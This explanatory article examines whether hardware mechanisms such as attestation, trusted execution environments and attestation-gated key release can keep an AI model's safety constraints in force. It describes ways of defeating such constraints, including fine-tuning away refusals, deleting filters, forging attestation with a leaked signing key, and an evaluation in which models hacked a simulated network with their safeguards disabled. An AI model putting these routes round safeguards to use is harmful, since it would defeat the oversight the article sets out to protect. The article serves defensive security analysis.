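# Can hardware keep a deployed AI model's safety constraints in place?

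## Safety constraints and the hardware root of trust

A safety constraint on an AI model is a rule about what the model may do or where it may run, such as "do not help anyone make a nerve agent" or "run only in these data centres". Developers enforce most of these rules through training or software, and a person who controls the computer can usually change both. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed moving part of the enforcement into hardware, which is much harder to alter. The proposals build on security features that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA already sell, mostly to let companies process private data on rented machines without the machines' owner reading it. Whether these features can also keep a safety constraint in place depends on the security of every step between a key inside the chip and the answer a user receives.

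### Weights, and who has them

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set by training. There are often hundreds of billions of them, stored in ordinary files. A separate program, the inference engine, loads them into memory and combines them with the user's prompt to compute an answer. Inference engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp are free to download, so anyone who has the weights in readable form can run the model and change it.

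A full copy of a large AI model can fit on a single disk drive. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports speed tests on a model with 397 billion weights, stored at one byte each, so a copy takes up about 400 gigabytes. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a primer from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a model "essentially just a collection of numbers" and argues that this makes AI harder to govern than nuclear weapons, which need rare and detectable material.

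With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the files and lets customers send prompts over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the files. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a case in between, in which a manufacturer sells devices with a machine-learning model inside and wants to stop even the buyer from seeing it. Locking the weights can help only while someone is still keeping them secret. Once a developer has published them in readable form, the only hardware constraints left are those built into the chips that people run them on.

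### Three places for a constraint

Some constraints are part of the model's weights. A developer trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests, and this trained refusal stays in the weights when they are copied or moved. But it is spread through the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so no one can lock it separately, and further training can weaken it.

Other constraints are in software around the model. These safeguards include filters that check the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer after the model produces it. Gloria Z sketches a fuller version, in which safety classifiers check every input and a second AI system makes the moderation decisions about whatever they flag. A safeguard can be much stricter than the model itself, but it does nothing if the person running the inference engine leaves it out.

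The remaining place to put safety constraints is the hardware, where rules concern which software, weights or devices may run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed 20 mechanisms for controlling AI through computing resources. One proposed scheme cuts a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, and another disables functions if the chip cannot verify its location. Other designs release the key to encrypted weights only to approved machines, or seal a second "guarantee" processor in with the AI chip to check what the chip does. Ansari rates most of the rules that would act inside the chip as still needing research and development. The enforcement tools rated as deployable now are administrative: export controls, reporting duties, and cloud companies closing accounts.

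A chip can check a signature, compare two numbers or count operations, but it can't judge whether a prompt about chemistry is dangerous. So in most designs the hardware protects a constraint indirectly, by making sure that the approved weights and filters are the ones that run.

### From a fused key to a signed report

A hardware root of trust is a key and a small amount of fixed logic in a chip, on which all later checks depend. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe it as a starting point that users trust implicitly, and recommend keeping it as small as possible. They also point out that if it is made unchangeable, nobody can patch a flaw in it.

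NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, are the best-studied example. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses in each GPU's silicon. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the key. NVIDIA signs a certificate for each key so that outsiders can tell a genuine GPU from an imitation. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct much of this from patents, driver code and intercepted traffic because NVIDIA has not published full specifications. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the logic that the rest of the system depends on.

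When a GPU with secure boot powers on, it first runs code from read-only memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated processor that starts this way and sets up the chain of trust before any other firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) may run. The processor checks NVIDIA's digital signature on the next piece of firmware and starts that piece only if the signature is valid. A remote observer cannot learn from secure boot which signed version is running or which programs were loaded afterwards.

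**Measurement.** That information comes from hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, and security engineers call the hash of a loaded component its measurement. Computer Science Wiki gives an example using SHA-224, whose output is 224 bits long. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins 730e109b. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence adds only one byte, but the new hash begins 619cba8e and differs from the first in 111 of its 224 bits.

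This happens because the function cuts its input into blocks and mixes each block into a running value over 64 rounds. A single differing bit changes several others in the next round, and the differences keep spreading until each bit of the result has about an even chance of flipping. Changing one of the 397 billion weights alters the hash as much as the full stop did. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody has a practical way to find such a pair for the SHA-2 functions in common use.

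Computers measure their software in layers. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device whose read-only code measures the bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), after which the bootloader measures the operating system's core. A protected register can hold the running record. At each step the hardware updates it as follows:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement of the next component)

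Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Each stage measures the next one before starting it, so a malicious component can add further entries but cannot remove its own.

In attestation, the hardware signs the measurements, because a remote party can't rely on them if the machine's owner could have forged them. An NVIDIA GPU derives a signing key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the key to sign a report with 64 records. Each record contains the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

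Birkholz and colleagues name three parties in a remote check. An Attester produces the evidence, a Verifier appraises it, and a Relying Party decides what to do with the result. For a GPU, the Verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of that root, in case a tampered driver has supplied a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Then it compares the measurements with expected values from NVIDIA. To stop the machine's owner from sending an old report, the Verifier can issue a fresh random number that the new report must include.

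Attestation becomes enforcement only when someone withholds something from a machine that fails the check, because the check itself does not stop a modified machine from running. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service in which the customer's program closes the connection before sending any data if the environment is not genuine or has loaded unexpected code. Enforcing a safety constraint usually means withholding the key that decrypts the model's weights.

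### Trusted execution environments

Secure boot and measurement mainly cover the moment of loading. While a program runs, its data sits in memory, where the owner of an ordinary server can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to prevent this. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data, or change the code. These parties may include other customers' programs on the same machine, the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the building.

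The definition specifies only "a level of assurance". The stated aim is to make attacks uneconomic, and the Consortium excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing a chip under an electron microscope, and sabotage of the processor at the factory. It also excludes denial of service, since an operator can always cut the power. This last exclusion matters little for safety constraints, because a model can't violate them when it isn't running.

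The current designs for central processing units (CPUs) are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so existing software runs inside it without changes. The CPU's main memory sits on separate chips that an intruder could unplug or tap, so a circuit in the CPU encrypts everything the virtual machine sends to memory, using a key unique to that virtual machine.

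A trusted execution environment (TEE) on an AI accelerator such as a GPU cannot operate alone, because a TEE on the CPU has to set it up and pass it data. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU computes with them. That memory sits inside the same package as the processor, where tapping it would probably destroy the chip, and a firewall keeps the rest of the machine out. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall on an NVIDIA H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, by reading about four million positions in its control registers from outside. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and they call on NVIDIA to explain what those registers do.

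The connections between processors need protection as well. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared area of memory that the operator can see but not decipher. Large models also need several GPUs at once. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that traffic between Hopper GPUs stays unencrypted even in the protected eight-GPU mode, whereas the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. Ansari's survey still treats the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation, which was true of earlier products. On a Blackwell system with an Intel CPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection covers the weights on the CPU, on the CPU-GPU link, in GPU memory and between GPUs. The slowdown is modest. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and its own tests show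 throughput losses of 1% to 7.5%.

### Copying, fine-tuning and unauthorised hardware

This kind of arrangement is easy to defend while the approved model runs on the approved machine. Three events test whether it still works under other conditions.

*The model is copied.* A thief, an employee or a customer duplicates the weight files. The copy is bit-for-bit identical, so it has the same hash and the same trained refusals, and no measurement can distinguish it from the original. Safeguards outside the weight files are not copied. The copier's options then depend on whether the files are encrypted and who can get the key.

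*The model is fine-tuned.* Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. Someone may do it to remove refusals, or for a harmless purpose that weakens them by accident. New weights have a new hash, so a machine that accepts only listed hashes will reject them. However, one common method leaves the original files unchanged and adds a small file of corrections, called an adapter, so a check that covers only the original files will still pass. Gloria Z states the general requirement that the measurement must cover every component that influences what the model does. When fine-tuning is legitimate, somebody must also decide whether to add each new version to the list.

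A model can also run on unauthorised hardware, meaning any machine that the party setting the rules has not approved, such as an older GPU, a foreign chip or a server with the protection switched off. Nobody asks such a machine for an attestation report, so the model will run there if the weights are readable.

In practice the events can come together, as when someone steals a model, moves it to a private server and fine-tunes it there.

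### What the machine loaded and what the model does

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) considers an operator who tells a regulator that a particular audited model is in use. The operator's own software keeps the signed log of everything the model does, so the log can be complete and correctly signed even if the operator has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter.

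Sokolov built a small demonstration of how attestation could expose the swap. An emulated security chip held a number standing in for the model's measurement. The check flagged a mismatch when Sokolov changed the number, and it also caught an old report sent a second time. The test used no real security chip and hashed no real model, so it supports the scheme's logic but doesn't show how strong the scheme is. It also assumed that the model is measured, which Sokolov notes is not true of all deployments. The GPU report that Gu and colleagues describe identifies the GPU's firmware and configuration, so a GPU can pass that check with any weights in its memory unless software in the CPU's TEE also hashes the weights.

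A matching hash gives the Verifier good evidence that the machine loaded the approved files. But a safety constraint usually concerns which requests the model then declines and what the filter lets through. Gloria Z makes the same point about ordinary software. A program that forwards all its users' data to another server can run unaltered inside a TEE, with a perfect attestation report, and the users still have no privacy. Similarly, if the approved list includes the hash of a model that gives instructions for a nerve agent to anyone who phrases the request as fiction, the machine will load that model.

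## Stating the guarantee so that it can be judged

Nobody can test the claim that "the chip enforces safety", because it doesn't specify which rule the chip enforces or against whom. Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, recommends specifying the threat first, then the assurance that would address it, and only then the mechanism.

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a bank, which wants to run it on its own servers. The threat is that one of the bank's administrators copies the weights and sells them. The developer needs assurance that nobody with administrator access can read the weights. One mechanism that might provide this is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to a TEE. Another is to keep the model in the developer's own data centre and sell access over the internet, which requires no special chip at the bank. A developer who started by assuming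 the chip was needed could easily miss the second option.

Starting from the mechanism can also mean adopting a threat model designed for somebody else. NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for cloud customers who share machines. Ansari quotes a study from the research organisation RAND, which found that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". That is reasonable for a cloud company, which has no reason to attack its own GPUs, but an owner who wants to escape a safety constraint has a reason to attack the chip and physical access to it.

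Heim also points out that no hardware mechanism can tell good AI from bad AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives part of the reason: researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to another party. It names computing power as one of the more promising things to verify instead. An H100 already records its arithmetic operations, data traffic and power use. According to Ansari, software using signals like these has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Even if the software were perfect, it would only recognise training, and training a model to design vaccines is much like training one to design toxins.

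A testable guarantee is therefore conditional. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asks what it would take to secure a given asset against an adversary with a given capability. For the bank, the guarantee might read: "For one year, a person with full administrator access who does not open the machines cannot obtain readable weights, provided that the chip makers' signing keys stay secret." The developer can hire testers, give them that access and see whether they obtain readable weights.

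### Five questions

"Safety" also needs breaking up, since an arrangement can succeed in one respect and fail in another. The guarantee consists of answers to five questions:

1. **Are the weights secret?** The answer is no as soon as one person outside the protected boundary has a readable copy, including a forgotten backup.
2. **Are the weights and code unaltered?** Adapters count, and so do the instructions the operator places before each prompt.
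3. **Did the safeguard run?** A machine can load an approved filter and still send some requests around it, so this question applies to each request.
4. **Is the device approved?** It should be a genuine chip with current firmware, and it should be one that the party setting the rules has accepted.
5. **Does the model behave as required?** This concerns the answers that users receive, including users who are trying to get round the rules.

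Which of the five properties matter depends on the constraint. "Run only in these data centres" depends mostly on secrecy and device approval, and it could hold perfectly even for a model that answers every dangerous question. "Do not help anyone make a nerve agent" requires good behaviour, along with the other four properties wherever someone might steal the model, change it or remove its filters. A hospital using an open-weight model may care a great deal that nobody has altered it, even though its weights are public.

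A vendor's evidence usually addresses one or two of these questions. For instance, a signed attestation report can help answer the second and fourth without addressing the fifth.

### Who is attacking

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides the most widely used vocabulary for attackers. It defines five classes of operation and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop operations of the matching class.

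| Level | Operations it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attempts of moderate effort | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, some of which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
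| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND built the scheme from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, which the experts scored for feasibility. Eight of the 38 were probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for states. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the most capable attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

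For hardware, the important boundary is SL4, where RAND first calls for confidential computing (running programs inside TEEs). In mid-2024 RAND judged the technology promising but not ready for production, and judged SL5 "currently not possible". Products have improved since then, as the multi-GPU protection on Blackwell shows, but a developer needs more than these products to reach SL4. RAND's benchmark for that level also includes all the measures from SL1 to SL3, hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, and four independent layers of security, compared with eight for SL5.

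The levels are still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply them to research secrets as well as weights, and note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach the top level. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked industry and government experts what mattered most in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof secure weight module, a sealed device for holding the weights, came eighth.

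The main limitation for judging a safety constraint is that RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It expressly excluded tampering with a model and misuse through its normal interface. A developer that truthfully reports SL4 has answered the first of the five questions for most state attackers, but has given only indirect evidence on the other four.

### The falling cost of skilled attack

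RAND's classes rank operations by their resources and capabilities, and AI models are making one of those resources, expertise, much easier to obtain. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

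Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage to get through it, and its fastest run cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed $429.

These prices come from conditions that favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

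Still, the hobbyists in RAND's lowest class can afford $168. RAND's experts scored what each class could do in 2024, and warned that some scores might change substantially. A guarantee that relies on attackers lacking skilled staff therefore needs a date and a plan to retest it when stronger models appear. Defenders can use the same models for that testing.

The institute's result also makes the first question more important, because a thief who obtained readable weights could run GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, much as the institute did.

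### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident

Zero Energy tested a network, and nobody in it touched a chip. But an owner who wants to defeat a rule enforced by hardware can open the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced adversaries, possibly states, as an open challenge.

Ansari argues that perfect protection is the wrong standard. A tamper-proof device would defeat every attempt to interfere with it, while a tamper-evident device may not stop tampering but retains traces that an inspector can find later, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. Ansari models this approach on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of discovering it.

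The argument depends on who the attacker is. Companies trying to avoid licence fees will mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, which existing techniques can address. Well-funded groups outside government could attack some chips physically. For both groups, Ansari wants circumvention to cost more than compliance. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Ansari worries more about a state corrupting the design or the factory, since a single hidden flaw would be in every chip of a production run.

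This reasoning works well for rules about large amounts of computing. If a treaty limits how much a country may train, a few doctored chips among 10,000 make little difference, and inspectors have time to find them. It works badly for keeping weights secret, because an attacker needs to defeat only one machine that holds a readable copy, and finding the broken seal a month later does not undo the theft. Evidence of tampering is more useful for the second, third and fourth questions, where discovery can end a continuing violation. Even then, somebody needs the power to act and access to inspect the machines, which the IAEA has because governments consented to it.

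### Putting the links together

Once each question has an attacker and a period attached, an evaluator can give each answer a probability and ask how likely the whole arrangement is to hold. The figures here are invented. Suppose that over one year, against one kind of attacker, the chances are as follows:

- the weights stay secret: 0.99
- the weights and code stay unaltered: 0.98
- the safeguard runs on every request: 0.95
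- only approved devices run the model: 0.90

If the four are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes no other failure more or less likely, the chance that all of them hold is their product:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

Even if four links each sound reliable, there is about a one-in-six chance that at least one will fail during the year. The 0.83 is only the probability that the approved model and filter ran as intended, and it doesn't account for the fifth question.

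Independence is a strong assumption, but the total hardly depends on it. The four links have failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The probability that at least one fails is at most their sum, 0.18, and it reaches 0.18 only if no two links ever fail together. The arrangement therefore holds with probability between 0.82 and 0.90, however the links are related. The upper limit is the probability that the weakest link holds.

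Dependence between the links changes how bad a failure is. If the links are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10, or one in a million. If they share a secret, such as the key that signs attestation reports, one leak can break all four while every check still passes. Someone who obtains the signing key can make an unapproved machine appear genuine, so the fourth link fails. The service holding the decryption key accepts that machine's report as valid and releases the decryption key to it, so the weights are no longer secret. The attacker can then change the model or remove the filter while sending out reports that list the approved versions of both.

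Suppose this leak has a probability of 0.01 and is the only way the weights can get out, and that each link is as reliable as before. If the remaining failures are independent, the chance that everything holds rises slightly, to about 0.85, because some failures now coincide. But the chance of losing everything at once rises from one in a million to one in a hundred.

Shared secrets weaken backup layers in a similar way. If two independent layers each fail 10% of the time, both fail at once 1% of the time. If both rely on the same key and fail only when it leaks, both fail at once 10% of the time, so the second layer adds no protection. This is why RAND asks for *independent* layers at its upper levels.

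The number of machines also matters. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND notes that with many attempts, at least one is more likely to succeed. If a developer places the weights at 100 customer sites, and each site independently has a 0.99 chance of keeping them secret for the year, the chance that no site leaks them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

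## Locking the weights to approved machines

A developer can deliver a model's weights in encrypted form and hand over the decryption key only after a machine passes an attestation check. Engineers call this key release. A bank that licenses a model could then run it on its own servers, but the bank's administrators could not read the weights file.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, built an early prototype with the startup Mithril Security and described it in *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023). In the paper's scenario, a "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower" to run on the borrower's own computers, but does not trust the borrower with the weights. The prototype kept the weights inside an Intel TEE, reported how much computing the borrower did, and gave the custodian an off-switch that the borrower could not remove.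 The institute suggested that the United States could one day lease advanced models to its allies this way. It also warned that the prototype might not be ready for real use, because it ran on slow CPUs and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures.

Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted numbers, so the weights would never have to be decrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic (the developer of Claude), judges it too immature for models of this size. *OpenPcc* (2026), an academic design for private AI services, reports that one such system produces about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes. Practical designs therefore decrypt the weights, but only inside a TEE.

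### How a machine gets the key

The confidential computing company OPAQUE published an open standard for key release, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design follows much the same sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. It can sit on the bank's ordinary disks. The key stays with a key broker, a server that decides who may have it.
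2. The bank starts the approved serving software inside a TEE. The software creates a pair of transport keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can open it.
3. The software asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that works only once.
4. The CPU signs an attestation report, and so does the GPU if the developer requires it. The evidence ties together the challenge, the measurement of the running software and the public transport key.
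5. The broker checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the evidence is fresh. It also compares the measurement with the one the developer approved.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the public transport key and sends it. The software opens it and decrypts the weights in protected memory. If anything fails to match, the broker sends no key.

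The transport key matters more than it might seem to. A signed report shows that a genuine machine somewhere is running the approved software, but a public key that arrives alongside the report could belong to anyone. An administrator could forward a genuine report with a different public key attached and receive a decryption key that opens on a laptop. *OpenPcc* closes this gap using a spare field in the CPU's report, which the hardware signs along with everything else:

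report field = H(challenge ‖ public transport key)

As before, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The recipient recomputes the hash from the challenge and the key that came with the report. If someone has swapped the key, the two hashes differ.

Developers commonly use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the key server, encrypts the data key. The developer can then change the second key by re-encrypting a few dozen bytes rather than 400 gigabytes of weights.

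### The same file on three machines

Suppose first that the bank runs the approved software on the approved server. The reports match, the broker sends the key, and the model loads. Employees can send prompts and receive answers. An administrator who controls the operating system outside the TEE can stop or restart the model, but sees only encrypted data in the memory that holds the weights.

An administrator might change the serving software on that server to write the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk. Even a one-line edit changes the software's measurement, so the broker doesn't send the key. Resubmitting last week's report also fails, because it contains last week's challenge. If the administrator instead runs an unaltered copy of the software on a second approved server and submits that server's report, the broker encrypts the key for the second server, and the altered software can't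 decrypt it.

The administrator's remaining option is to start the approved software, let it receive the key, and interfere afterwards. Exploiting a bug in the running program, for instance, would not change the measurement. Good designs leave few ways to access the running software. *OpenPcc* removes remote login, the command shell and the package manager from the software image that runs inside the TEE. The check also blocks harmless changes. A security patch alters the measurement just as sabotage does, so the bank has to wait for the developer to approve the new version.

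Finally, suppose a thief copies the encrypted file to a private machine. An old gaming PC, for example, has no TEE, so it cannot produce a valid report. Trying all of the roughly 10^77 possible 256-bit keys would take more than 10^51 years, even at a billion billion keys per second.

A thief with a genuine server of the right type is harder to stop. If the thief installs the approved software, the server's measurement will match the bank's, because the measurement depends on the software and not on who owns the machine. A broker that should serve only the bank therefore has to check which individual device is making the request, or require the bank to log in. If it does neither, the thief can use the model but still can't read the weights, which go only into approved software.

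In each case, the result depended on which machine requested the key and what software it was running. The lock helps safety by keeping the weights on machines that have the safeguards. It adds no constraint to the model itself, and the broker would also have released the key for a model with no refusals. If the measured software includes the filter, an administrator who deletes the filter loses access to the key, though the key's release alone doesn't prove that the filter checked a particular prompt.

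### Taking the key back

According to Pogorelec, a developer using the Weight Custody Manifest can withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. For example, the bank's licence might expire, or researchers might find a flaw in the CPU model it uses. The broker then refuses the next request.

A model that is already running, however, has its weights decrypted in memory. NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as typically a one-time event at startup, so refusing the next request has no effect until the server restarts, which could be months away. Refusal takes effect sooner only if the approved software requests permission at regular intervals, set by the developer, and erases the weights when it gets none. If the interval is an hour, the developer can shut the model down within an hour, but a broker failure lasting longer than that will also shut it down.

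Frequent renewal also conflicts with keeping the key server offline, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially dangerous models. They suggest connecting the server only when a machine needs to load the weights, which gives attackers less time to request a key. Software that has to renew its permission every hour needs a key server that is nearly always reachable.

### Who controls the key server and the software

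An attacker may find it easier to change the key broker's rules than to break a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the broker. The most convenient is the key-management service of the cloud company that hosts the model, under the developer's account. With this option, someone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights, even if every chip works correctly.

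The developer can avoid this by running a separate key server on its own machines. It must then protect the keys itself, secure the connection, and write correct code for checking attestation reports, which the paper describes as challenging, with potential pitfalls. The third option is a key server inside the TEE that runs the model, so the key never leaves protected memory. The paper interprets RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. Such a server is awkward to build because some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage, so the key would disappear when the machine switched off.

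The approved software must also not leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a small loader that decrypts the weights, runs the model and does nothing else. The loader contains no secrets, so the developer and the customer can both read its source code. It works with many models and shouldn't need frequent changes, so fewer new versions need approval.

Whoever compiles source code into a working program could add something, so reading the source isn't enough. The paper's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical, bit for bit. *OpenPcc* looked for this in the published private-AI designs of Apple, Google and Anthropic. Apple publishes its finished software images but only part of what an outsider would need to rebuild them. Google and Anthropic had published neither programs nor source code.

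Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's own version, which it calls early research. Most of the serving software stays outside the protected boundary, where engineers can change it often. The loader runs in a separate virtual machine and accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server. The signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the program. Because the methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI accelerators were not yet well established, Anthropic planned to rely on its computing providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. That may be acceptable in a large cloud company's data centre, but it would not protect weights from the bank, because the bank would itself be the computing provider.

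Approval rules can also be lenient. The client software in the *OpenPcc* prototype accepts a CPU whose security status is "OutOfDate", meaning it lacks current security updates. That flexibility is reasonable in a research prototype, but a key broker with the same rule would release weights to a chip with published, unpatched flaws, and the exchange would still count as successful. Anyone evaluating one of these systems should ask to see the conditions the broker applies.

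These measures don't protect unencrypted copies of the weights. Training normally happens outside a TEE, so an unencrypted copy exists before the developer encrypts anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend either destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted version is ready or training inside a TEE as well. Training inside a TEE could keep the weights secret even from the developer's own staff.

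### Keys for a single device

A car or a medical scanner may not be able to reach a key broker every time it starts. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) sends the key with the model, in a packet that only one device can open.

The design is for small devices in which the CPU and the AI processor share the same memory. To show why these devices need it, Naskar loaded three small models on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for robots and vehicles. Naskar then recovered every byte of the models' weights from the shared memory, using ordinary administrator rights and no software flaw.

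Each Tessera device would have its own pair of keys, with the private one fused into the chip. For each model, the developer picks a random 256-bit key, encrypts the weights with it, and prepares a packet for every device:

packet = Encrypt(device's public key, model key ‖ H(app's signing certificate))

The signing certificate identifies the company that signed the app. A secure area of the chip opens the packet and checks that the app requesting the model carries the right certificate. It then passes the model key to a decryption circuit between the main memory and the AI processor. The circuit decrypts the weights 64 bytes at a time, and the decrypted weights exist only briefly, in the AI processor's internal memory.

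Decryption should be fast because the chip can do most of the work while it waits for data. On three test computers, Naskar found that preparing to decrypt a 64-byte block took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds, while fetching data from memory took 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds. Naskar projects a 1.6% loss of memory bandwidth, but the model behind that figure leaves out some of the delays in real memory systems, and nobody has yet manufactured the chip.

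Doing without a broker has drawbacks. Once a device has its packet, nothing in the exchange requires it to contact the developer again, so the developer can't withdraw the key. The certificate identifies the app's publisher but not the exact version, so an old release with a known flaw would pass the check. The encryption hides the weights, but the decryption step that Naskar specifies does not check whether someone has altered them. Every device that runs the same encrypted file needs the same model key, so extracting one device's private key would expose the weights on all of them. Naskar's threat model excludes invasive attacks on the chip and deliberately induced faults, although a determined owner would have plenty of time to try both.

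### What OPAQUE has tested

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that the Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer". A developer needs that assurance before placing weights in someone else's building. OPAQUE has released the standard as a developer preview, with a software toolkit and a public suite of 91 tests, all of which pass.

The tests fall into four levels, with 32, 37, 12 and 10 cases. They all use synthetic certificates instead of ones from real chips, and the suite skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration is even further from a deployment, because it runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. The results show that the exchange's logic works as written, but they could not show that a chip keeps a key secret,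 because no chip was tested.

OPAQUE reports that it has also run the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100, and AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Two independent builds of the toolkit also produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs are better evidence because they used the kinds of machines a developer might approve. But they show an honest machine receiving its key, and a developer worried about the bank's administrator needs to know whether a skilled person with access to the server could get the weights out. Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key.

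### Models that need many GPUs

Older accounts often describe GPU protection as limited to one chip, which would rule out most large models. The 400-gigabyte model in NVIDIA's speed tests would fill five of the 80-gigabyte H100s used in *OpenPcc*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have up to a few trillion weights. At one byte each, three trillion weights would need 38 such GPUs. Their 2025 paper excluded the connections between accelerators.

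NVIDIA's current documents show that the limit has moved:

| System | GPUs protected together | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Inside the protected area |

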